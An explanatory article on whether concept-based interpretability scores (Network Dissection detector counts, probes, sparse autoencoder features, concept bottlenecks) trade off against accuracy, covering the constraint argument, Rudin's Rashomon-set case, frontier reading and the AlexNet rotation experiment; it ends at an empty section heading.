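# Concept-based interpretability scores and model accuracy: whether both can be pursued together

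## What do concept-based interpretability scores measure, and what does accuracy measure?

Concept-based interpretability research describes the inside of a neural network through properties people can name, such as "fur", "striped" or "plural noun". Researchers have devised many scores for how closely a network's parts, or its predictions, match those properties. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the right answer. Researchers disagree about whether a network can do well on both, largely because they use the word "interpretability" for different scores.

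A small image classifier might sort photographs into dogs, cars and aeroplanes. A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of the layer before, using weights, which are numbers set by training. The last layer gives each of the three labels a score. A unit is one neuron or, in the convolutional networks common in image work, one channel, which is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the whole picture. A unit's output for a given input is its activation, which is a single number for a neuron and a map of numbers for a channel. In a late layer of this classifier, one unit might have high activations on fur, another on wheels and a third on open sky, even though training adjusted the weights only to get the labels right. Such units exist in real networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows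 one that detects table lamps in a network trained only to classify places.

### Accuracy and perplexity

Researchers measure accuracy by setting aside some labelled photographs during training and counting how many the trained classifier labels correctly. If it labels 920 of 1,000 correctly, its accuracy is 92%. When there are hundreds of classes, papers usually report top-1 accuracy, which counts only the classifier's highest-ranked label, or top-5 accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct if the right label is among the five highest-ranked.

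Language models need a different measure, because a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways. Such a model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is its average uncertainty about the token that actually comes next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ) )

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of the N tokens in a test text. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect. Some papers instead report a language model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity.

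These numbers describe behaviour on one test set. If every aeroplane in the photographs hangs in a blue sky, the classifier can rely on its sky unit, reach 92%, and then mistake an aeroplane in a hangar for a car. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one of them robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Test items that end up in the training data can also inflate the result. High accuracy is good evidence that a network works on data like the test data, but it is not evidence of how the network works.

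### What counts as a concept

Researchers agree less about what a concept is than about what a right answer is. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) lists three desirable properties of concepts rather than defining them exactly. Examples of a concept should mean something on their own, look alike, and matter to the class that the network is predicting. A patch of black and white stripes is meaningful on its own, unlike a single pixel. According to *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), the most common definition in image work is a notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear".

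Barez and colleagues use "concept" more widely in their survey, for any distinct and reusable piece of information, whether or not people have a name for it. Most scores depend on the narrower sense, since somebody has to supply the labels or at least a description. This biases the scores, because a network may sort its inputs by a useful category that nobody has named, and a score based on human labels will not count that category. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that in their own method, a unit that matches an understandable concept scores badly if the concept is missing from their labelled images.

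### Pruning, probes and sparse autoencoders

Pruning means setting some of a trained network's weights to zero, or removing whole units. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) found that nearly all the methods in 81 papers follow the same basic recipe. Researchers train the network fully, give each weight an importance score (often just its absolute size), and remove the lowest-scoring weights. This lowers accuracy, so they train the remaining weights further to recover it, which is called fine-tuning. They then repeat the cycle. The pruning level is the share of weights removed, which *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) also uses as its target. Removing 20% of the remaining weights in each of ten rounds gives a pruning level of about 89%. Networks can undergo a surprising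 amount of pruning with little loss of accuracy, and Blalock and colleagues report that light pruning sometimes raises it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. To probe the toy classifier for fur, researchers run photographs with and without fur through the network, record the activations of one layer, and train the probe to predict "fur" or "no fur" from those activations. They then test the probe on photographs left out of its training. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each unit, and photographs with fur lie further along that direction. A probe can succeed even if no single unit in the layer represents fur, because the information may be spread across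 dozens of units.

That scattering is common. Single units often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, as if the fur unit also fired on brickwork, and a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to untangle the mixture without any labels. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

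‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction; the right-hand term punishes using many dictionary items at once, with λ setting how severely. Each dictionary item is a feature. With a dictionary eight times as long as the list of activations, a layer of 1,000 numbers would get 8,000 features, of which perhaps 32 are active at a time. The features arrive without names. A language model usually supplies those afterwards, by reading the passages on which a feature is most active and proposing a description.

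### Scores for units, for directions and for predictions

A score for a single unit measures how closely the places where the unit is active match the places where people have marked a concept. Bau and colleagues measure the overlap between the image regions that activate a unit most and the regions that carry a label. They call the unit a detector if the overlap passes a threshold, and they rate a layer by the number of different concepts that have a detector. A high value shows that strong activations of some units coincide with things people can name. It does not show what those units' weaker activations mean, or whether the network's answer depends on those units.

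The exact formula for an interpretability score matters. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) to compare four descriptions of an example unit that fires on pets.

| Description | Share of firing pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that fire the unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
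| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the overlap, which is the number of pictures that both fire the unit and fit the description divided by the number that do either, identifies the right description. Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. They randomly removed half of a concept's labels, or randomly added enough to double them, and checked whether the score fell, as it should when the description gets worse. Five measures passed: overlap, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision–recall curve. The share of firing pictures that fit the description failed, because doubling the labels did not lower it for any of the units tested. Yet researchers in effect compute this share when they show people a unit's top pictures and ask whether a phrase fits them, which is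 perhaps the most common evaluation.

Scores for directions come from probes and autoencoders. High probe accuracy shows that a simple classifier can recover the concept from the information in a layer, but the rest of the network may never use that information. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, if the furry animals were all photographed indoors, a "fur" probe could be detecting carpet.

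For autoencoder features, the usual measure is an auto-interpretability score, which is high when a language model can predict from a feature's description where the feature will be active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this measure on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the results. A large language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and, from the descriptions, judged whether marked tokens in a text had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the randomised versions scored lower. A control that received fresh noise in place of each token scored near chance, so the test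 was not simply too easy.

The randomised models are useless at predicting text, so a good score does not require a competent model. Their features mostly responded to one token or a handful of tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, but this did not raise their scores. A high score shows that the description predicts the feature's activity. It does not show whether the feature reflects anything the model learned, or whether it would turn up again if the autoencoder were retrained. Barez and colleagues note that often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features recur when researchers retrain it from a different random start.

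The remaining scores examine predictions made through named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first estimates the concepts (fur 0.9, wheels 0.1, sky 0.3) and then predicts "dog" from those estimates alone. The most obvious score measures how often the estimates agree with human labels. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) adds others. One ranks the concepts by how much each contributed to a prediction and counts how many of the top ones are present in the picture. If "horn" was decisive for "rhinoceros", the picture should show a horn. Another checks whether the estimate for "horn" came from the part of the image that contains the horn. In the paper's tests on bird photographs, models that derive their concept estimates from a ready-made network scored poorly. Even the most important concepts were often missing from the image, and when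 a concept was present, its estimate was often based on the whole bird or the wrong part. High scores would show that the stated reasons are true of the picture, but the estimates could still carry unnamed information that helps the final prediction.

### Three claims in the word "trade-off"

People who say that interpretability trades off against accuracy may mean any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a model can score high on one and low on the other, that existing models with higher scores on one tend to have lower scores on the other, or that raising one lowers the other.

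Bau and colleagues showed that their interpretability score can fall without a loss of accuracy. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, and replaced them with random mixtures of one another. In the toy classifier, this would turn the fur, wheel and sky units into three units that each respond to all three concepts. In AlexNet, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Accuracy need not change, because the mixing is a rotation of activation space, which the next layer can undo. The random language models of Heap and colleagues show the reverse, since their performance collapses while the interpretability score can stay high.

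Among existing models, however, Bau and colleagues found a positive correlation between the number of object detectors in a network's last convolutional layer and how well that layer's activations worked for a new task, recognising human actions. The fit was loose, since the network that did best on the new task had fewer object detectors than one with the same architecture trained on scenes. The correlation also doesn't show how deliberately adding detectors would affect accuracy, because deeper networks in the comparison tended to have more of them, and depth improves accuracy for other reasons.

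Finding out whether optimising one quantity harms the other requires an intervention, such as changing the training to raise the interpretability score and then measuring accuracy again. Even then, a loss of accuracy may only reflect a poor method of raising the score. The aim is to find the frontier, the set of models for which neither quantity can rise without the other falling. In one small experiment of this kind, Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and simplified the layers after it. The altered network had many more detectors, but its accuracy was half a percentage point lower. One network changed in two ways at once is not enough to locate the frontier.

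### Explaining a finished model and changing it

Much interpretability work studies a finished classifier by dissecting it, probing it or training an autoencoder on its activations. This leaves every weight unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy stays exactly the same, even if the explanation is wrong. Pruning the network, adding a penalty to its training or making it predict through concepts produces a new model, which may be less accurate. Barez and colleagues divide models built to be explainable into those with semantic constraints, where people fix the concepts in advance, and those with structural constraints, such as few connections, where the network learns its own concepts.

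A method's name doesn't reliably show whether it changes the model. The "post-hoc" concept bottlenecks that Aysel and colleagues tested are so called because they start from a finished network, but they replace its final classifier with one that takes only concept estimates as input, and they lose some accuracy as a result. Running a model on a sparse reconstruction of its own activity has a similar effect. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers replaced a whole class of processing blocks in an 18-layer language model with sparse, readable approximations. The modified model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

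## Why might making a model explainable cost accuracy?

Pruning, training penalties and concept bottlenecks all narrow the range of models that training can produce, which is the basis of the usual argument that explainability reduces accuracy. That argument holds for the training data, but accuracy depends on how well the model performs on new data.

### The constraint argument

Let H be the set of all models that a training method could produce, and H′ the part of it that counts as interpretable. Every model in H′ is also in H, so a full search of H can always do at least as well on the training data:

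lowest training error in H ≤ lowest training error in H′

Requiring a model to be explainable narrows the set of models that training can choose from, which may exclude the most accurate one. Any constraint, even an arbitrary one, can do this. But a larger set also contains more models that fit accidents of the training sample, such as the one dog that was sitting in a car. A model that has learned such accidents does worse on new data. This is called overfitting, and a constraint can reduce it.

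*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats the question formally without defining interpretability. It assumes only that someone can judge each model interpretable or not without consulting the training data. It then splits a trained model's error on new data into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error that any model available to training could reach. The estimation error is the extra error that comes from choosing a model using limited data. Restricting training to interpretable models can never lower the approximation error, but it may lower the estimation error, because it leaves fewer ways to overfit. Accuracy falls only if the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error drops.

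Suppose that one version of the toy classifier has no constraint, while another must predict from its estimates of fur, wheels and sky alone. With invented numbers, the errors might look like this:

| Training photographs | Classifier | Training error | Approximation error | Estimation error | Error on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | unconstrained | 0% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| 500 | constrained | 6% | 7% | 2% | 9% |
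| 500,000 | unconstrained | 3.9% | 4% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 500,000 | constrained | 6.9% | 7% | 0.1% | 7.1% |

The unconstrained classifier fits the training data better with either 500 or 500,000 photographs. With 500, the constraint raises accuracy on new photographs from 87% to 91%. With 500,000, it lowers accuracy from 95.5% to 92.9%, because there is little overfitting left to prevent and the three concepts leave out information needed for the task.

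How much data is enough depends on how flexible the set of models is. Dziugaite and colleagues measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the size of the largest group of examples that the set can label in every possible way. With m training examples, the largest gap between a model's training error and its true error is, with high probability, at most of the order of √(VC dimension / m), and the estimation error is at most twice that gap. When m far exceeds the VC dimension of H, the estimation error is already so small that a constraint can reduce it by almost nothing, so any rise in approximation error lowers accuracy. When data are scarcer, the constraint may reduce estimation error enough to offset the rise in approximation error.

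Constraining a set of models can also worsen the guarantee on accuracy. If the unconstrained set H contains a nearly perfect model, its error bound can shrink much faster, in proportion to VC dimension / m instead of the square root of that ratio, where m is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 examples then give a bound of 0.01. A constrained set with a VC dimension of 25 but no nearly perfect model gets √(25/10,000) = 0.05, which is a worse guarantee even though the set is simpler. For large neural networks, the VC dimension often exceeds the number of training examples, which makes the general bound useless. The effect of the constraint on accuracy then depends on the particular data and can only be determined by experiment.

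For scores based on single units, the rise in approximation error can be zero. Dziugaite and colleagues count two networks as different if their weights differ, even if they always produce the same outputs. AlexNet and the scrambled version that Bau and colleagues made of it can differ in this way. Requiring AlexNet's original number of detectors would exclude the scrambled network but keep AlexNet, which is equally accurate, so a requirement on what single units represent need not limit what the network as a whole can compute.

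Even when a good explainable model exists, it may be harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", which people can read. Even when such a rule fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably find one in a reasonable time, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Multiplying the rule out gives an equivalent chain of conditions, such as "(A or C or E) and (A or C or F)". Algorithms can learn such chains efficiently, although this takes more data than the search for the readable form. But with 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 64,000 possible conditions, so the chain may be too long to read.

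### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past arrests. On such data, she argues, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than a short list of rules or a simple weighted sum.

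One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a three-rule model with similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On its own, this is weak evidence against a trade-off, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and the best opaque model might be more accurate. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is a better test. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and explain it afterwards, but according to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well.

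She also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. The constraint argument treats the data as given, so it leaves out this route to higher accuracy.

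### Many good models: the Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for these results is that a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, develop the idea mathematically. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. For a set of models F and a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set contains every model f whose training loss L is close to that of the best model f*:

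Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the best model has a training error of 5% and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set of accurate models contains every model with an error of up to 6%. An interpretable model in the set would have a training error at most one point higher than the best model's. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) locates the trade-off in the case where none of the accurate models is interpretable. Choosing an interpretable model then means losing more accuracy than the tolerance allows.

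A large set of accurate models is more likely to include an interpretable one, but by how much depends on where the interpretable models lie. Semenova and colleagues first consider an artificial case in which the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 models. If 1% of all the models are accurate, a sample of 526 gives at least a 99% chance that the best simple model will come close to the best model overall. If only 0.1% are accurate, the same chance requires a sample of 5,156. Real interpretable models are not a random sample, though, and all of them might lie far from the accurate ones.

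Another of their theorems therefore replaces random sampling with conditions on the models. The loss must change smoothly, so that similar models have similar losses, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it. If the set is also large enough to hold many separate neighbourhoods, each neighbourhood contains an accurate simple model. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. Requiring a nearby simple model also assumes much of the conclusion. Applied to the best model alone, this requirement already implies a simple model with nearly the same loss, and a large Rashomon set only adds more of them. Someone who doubts that simple models can come close to the best one will not accept the condition.

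### Why images and text are harder to check

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends an easy check for tabular data: run several kinds of algorithm, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. Similar results suggest a large Rashomon set. For some kinds of model, researchers can list every member of the set. *VAR* (2025) names decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up one curve for each input column.

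Nobody can list all the good models for a neural network of useful size. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) instead collects the good models that particular training procedures reach. Such a sample could miss an accurate, interpretable network even if one exists. Comparing how well different algorithms perform is easier but does not help much either, because deep networks clearly outperform other algorithms on images, as Rudin acknowledges. It is also unclear which models would count as simple. A short list of columns makes a model of tabular data readable, but a short list of pixels is meaningless, and a model that only counts words is readable but ignores their order.

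*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents what it calls the first method for approximating a Rashomon set in computer vision. It explores only networks that are designed to be interpretable, so it cannot show whether accurate networks in general include interpretable ones.

Noise may be another reason why Rudin's examples favour her case. *VAR* cites theoretical work in which noisy data lead to larger Rashomon sets. Whether someone will be arrested again or default on a loan depends on many things that are missing from tabular data, so many models end up about equally good. Whether a photograph shows a dog is rarely so uncertain.

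In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz argue that developers can sometimes resolve the trade-off without moral judgements about how much accuracy to give up. One way, which they take from Rudin, is to use an interpretable model where it is just as accurate, but they note that this depends on structured data, while machine learning is most useful on other kinds. They know of no proof that a general trade-off exists, and they doubt that anyone could easily produce one while "interpretability" has no fixed definition. Where a loss of accuracy is real, they say the choice may still be easy. For example, AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and a readable decision tree that predicted them badly would be of little use.

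For images, Rudin's main evidence is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts it has learned from training examples, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the similarities. She reports that these prototype networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they started from. Grote and Buchholz note that this changes the meaning of "interpretable". Models for tables were interpretable because they were simple, whereas a prototype network still uses a deep network to compute the similarities and is interpretable because of the domain knowledge built into it. This constraint is looser than simplicity and rules out fewer models, so it should reduce accuracy less.

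### How to read a frontier

A plot with accuracy on one axis and an interpretability score on the other makes these disputes easier to judge. Suppose researchers have trained four image classifiers on the same data:

| Model | Accuracy | Concepts with a detector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20 |
| B | 93% | 60 |
| C | 88% | 90 |
| D | 90% | 50 |

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls a method dominated if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here B dominates D. No model dominates A, B or C, so these three form the frontier. Going from A to B raises the score by 40 detectors and lowers accuracy by two points, while going from B to C raises the score by 30 and lowers accuracy by five points. If a single model were best on both measures, it alone would form the frontier, and there would be no trade-off among the models tested.

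At least three of the five points of accuracy that D loses relative to A come from the way D was made, because B has more detectors than D and loses only two points. A researcher who had trained only A and D could wrongly attribute the whole loss to D's 30 extra detectors. Going from D to B improves both measures, but this doesn't refute a trade-off, because any dominated model leaves room to improve on one measure without losing on the other. The frontier is also provisional, since a new method that reached 95% accuracy with 60 detectors would knock both A and B off it. For this reason, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises comparing whole frontiers, with each method run at many settings, as researchers have done for language models trained with few connections.

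Rudin criticises a well-known diagram of the trade-off, from the US defence research agency DARPA, on similar grounds. The diagram has no units and no data behind it. She suggests it would be unfair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network. She also warns that anyone can always create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy drops.

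For some simple models, researchers can establish part of the true frontier. CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule model, minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS finds the exact minimum, so no other rule list can be both shorter and more accurate on the training data. Repeating the search with other values of λ gives other points on the frontier. Neural network training has no such guarantee, so a frontier measured for networks shows only the best results researchers have achieved so far.

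### Comparisons on real tasks

The broadest direct comparison on tabular data supports Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven generalised additive models against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They searched widely for good settings, using 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Other comparisons do find a loss of accuracy. According to the review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), opaque ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, although the difference was limited.

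Some of the measured loss of accuracy comes from the limits of the interpretable methods available at the time. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that predicts from the features of a sparse autoencoder. It beat the other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, and on one large dataset it did slightly worse than XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. If its features are as readable as the older interpretable models, those models gave up more accuracy than interpretability required.

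The opaque models have improved as well. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports benchmark results in which a neural network built for tables ranks more than 300 rating points above a carefully tuned XGBoost. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) finds TabPFN-3 better than CatBoost, another strong tree-based method, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Credit scoring is one of Rudin's examples. An interpretable model that once matched the best tree-based methods may now be less accurate than the best opaque models, so findings of "no trade-off" need to be retested when stronger opaque models appear.

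Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 real datasets. Methods that explicitly search for compact models took significantly longer to train, as the theory of hard-to-find rules would suggest. They did not rank the methods by interpretability because they saw no objective way to compare, say, the size of a tree with the number of terms in an equation. Without a shared score, the methods cannot be placed on a single frontier between accuracy and interpretability.

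The company Guide Labs directly tested the effect of a constraint on language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without a module that routes predictions through a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, varying training compute by a factor of about a thousand. They report that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance scales and that the performance penalty does not grow with model size. Their fitted curves improve faster with the module, but they attribute this to a handicap in small models. The module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, compared with about 4% of their final model, Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. That gap combines the effects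 of the module and of less training, so it does not show how large either effect is.

The module's unnamed concepts also loosen the constraint, as does a residual path that carries whatever the named and unnamed concepts miss. Madsen and colleagues attribute about 88% of the strength of Steerling-8B's predictions to the module, but this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a high value does not show that people can understand most of what drives a prediction.

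All four interpretability scores improved with compute, as did performance. There could still be a trade-off between interpretability and performance at every fixed budget, because extra compute can raise the levels of both that are achievable together. Within a fixed budget, no single way of dividing the compute between model size and training text was best for all four interpretability scores. Training a smaller model on more text brought the named concepts closer to their labels, while training a larger model on less text did more to separate the named concepts from the unnamed ones.

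## Does an accurate image network need units that match human concepts?

An accurate image network does not need units that match human concepts. Bau and colleagues made a scrambled version of AlexNet that is as accurate as the original but has far fewer concept detectors. This example doesn't show what training usually produces, so researchers have compared trained networks, at first by counting concept detectors and later by testing whether people can predict what activates a unit.

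### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Bau and colleagues started from Broden, a collection of labelled images that merges several older datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels, and one pixel can have several labels. A pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Network Dissection then scores a layer as follows:

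1. Run every Broden image through the network and record each unit's activation map, which shows how strongly the unit responds at each position.
2. For each unit, find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region where the activation is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the unit's region and the concept's region by the number in either. This overlap is also called intersection over union, or IoU.
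5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit is a detector for the concept.

The layer's score, its number of unique detectors, counts each detected concept once.

Suppose the collection held only ten images of 10,000 pixels each. The top 0.5% of a unit's activations would then cover 500 pixels. If lamps cover 1,200 pixels, and 300 of the unit's 500 pixels lie on lamps, then

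IoU = 300 / (500 + 1,200 − 300) = 300 / 1,400 ≈ 0.21

This is far above the cut-off, which is lenient. Only 66 pixels on lamps would be enough (66 / 1,634 ≈ 0.0404), so a unit could count as a lamp detector even if 87% of its strongest response fell outside the lamps. The cut-off is harder to reach for large concepts. If sky covered 30,000 pixels, a unit that responded only to sky could reach at most 500 / 30,000 ≈ 0.017, so it would not count as a sky detector.

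Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The activation threshold has more effect on what a unit appears to detect. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a threshold looser than 0.5%, the best label for both is "brown". They also warn that the method misses concepts that several units represent jointly, and that counting unique detectors may favour large networks.

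To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most strongly activated each AlexNet unit. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. For these units, they accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few words for simple visual patterns.

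### The rotation argument

Earlier work had suggested that random mixtures of units were as meaningful as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues scrambled AlexNet's units to test this idea. Two units are enough to show how such a rotation works. Suppose the toy classifier has a fur unit and a wheel unit, and a 45-degree turn replaces them with

new unit 1 = (fur + wheel) / √2

new unit 2 = (wheel − fur) / √2

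| Image patch | Fur unit | Wheel unit | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | −2.83 |
| wheel | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

New unit 1 responds equally to fur and wheels, so it detects neither. New unit 2 still responds most to wheels, so the turn has reduced the number of unique detectors from two to one.

Now suppose the next layer computes a "dog" score as 2 × fur − 1 × wheel. This gives 8 for the fur patch and −4 for the wheel patch. After the turn, the layer can use the weights 0.71 and −2.12 instead:

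fur patch: 0.71 × 2.83 + 2.12 × 2.83 = 2 + 6 = 8

wheel patch: 0.71 × 2.83 − 2.12 × 2.83 = 2 − 6 = −4

The scores are the same as before, so the classifier's answers are too. The general argument works for any number of units. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, and let g be the rest of the network, so that the prediction is g(f(x)). A rotation Q turns the activations into Q f(x). Its reverse is the transposed matrix Qᵀ, and QᵀQ changes nothing. If the rest of the network first applies Qᵀ, its output is

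g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x))

This holds for every image, including images that nobody has tested.

With 256 units, each new unit is a mixture of all the old ones, with weights typically about 1/16 in magnitude. AlexNet lost 80% of its detectors under this full rotation and fewer under smaller rotations. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects. Both lost detectors, and the places network, which started with more, lost more.

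Zhou and colleagues also checked whether training could find suitable weights for the next layers without being given Qᵀ. They took an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3%, froze its convolutional layers, then reset and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated activations, so the upper layers learned almost equally well from both.

The argument proves that accuracy does not determine the number of detectors, but it does not show that ordinary training produces networks like the rotated one. If trained units were no more aligned with concepts than random directions are, a random rotation would leave the number of detectors about the same, so the 80% drop is evidence that training tends to align units with concepts. AlexNets trained from different random starting weights also ended up with similar numbers of detectors. The researchers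 added the rotation as an extra step after training, and an ordinary AlexNet layer could not produce the −2.83 of new unit 2 because AlexNet sets negative activations to zero.

The argument also doesn't show that an accurate network can do without the concepts, because a rotation keeps all the information in the layer. A linear probe for fur would work equally well before and after the rotation. The toy classifier may well have to represent fur somewhere to recognise dogs, but it doesn't need to do so in a single unit.

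A rotation can also raise an interpretability score. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) take a trained network and search, without concept labels, for new axes such that each position in an image scores highly on only a few of them. The new axes did better than the network's own units on two scores derived from Network Dissection. The method does not retrain the network, so its accuracy stayed the same.

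### Changes in training

Comparing networks trained in different ways shows whether training itself can change the number of detectors, and what happens to accuracy when it does. Bau, Zhou and their colleagues trained several variants of AlexNet to recognise places:

| Change to AlexNet | Effect on accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| batch normalisation added | 50.0% → 50.5% | significantly fewer |
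| dropout removed | 50.0% → 49.2% | more for textures, fewer for objects |
| last convolutional layer three times as wide | about 0.5 points lower | many more |
| all convolutional layers but the first three times as wide | about 0.5 points higher | many more |

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations during training. The drop in detectors shows that a common training technique, not just an artificial rotation, can lower the score while accuracy rises slightly. Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes as it learns, but they did not test this.

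The network with nearly all its layers widened improved on both measures. Some of the gain in detectors may come from having more units, since a layer with 768 has more chances to match a label than one with 256. But widening the last layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. This could be because AlexNet cannot separate more concepts, or because recognising places does not require more.

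The training task also affects which detectors appear. Networks trained to recognise places have more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs has almost no colour detectors, since its input has no colour. Two equally good networks can therefore have very different scores if they were trained on different tasks.

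### Detectors and accuracy on new tasks

Bau and colleagues found a positive correlation between object detectors and accuracy on a new task, which seems to suggest that detectors are useful. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on three more datasets, which covered indoor scenes, scenes in general, and objects. In each case, they trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of a network's last convolutional layer.

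In all these comparisons, however, the networks form two clusters. The supervised networks, which learned from images people had labelled, have many object detectors and do well on the new tasks. The self-supervised networks learned from tasks that need no human labels, such as solving image puzzles or predicting the order of video frames. They have few object detectors and do worse. Such clusters produce a positive correlation even if, within each cluster, networks with more detectors are no more accurate. Learning from human labels could plausibly cause both the detectors and the better accuracy. The new tasks also use human categories, which may favour networks that have already learned them.

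The rotation argument rules out the explanation that networks are more accurate on new tasks because their single units match concepts. Rotating the units would remove most of the detectors but none of the information a linear classifier needs, since the classifier can undo the rotation just as AlexNet's next layer can. If detectors and accuracy on new tasks are correlated, it must be because both depend on what the network has learned.

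### Testing units on people

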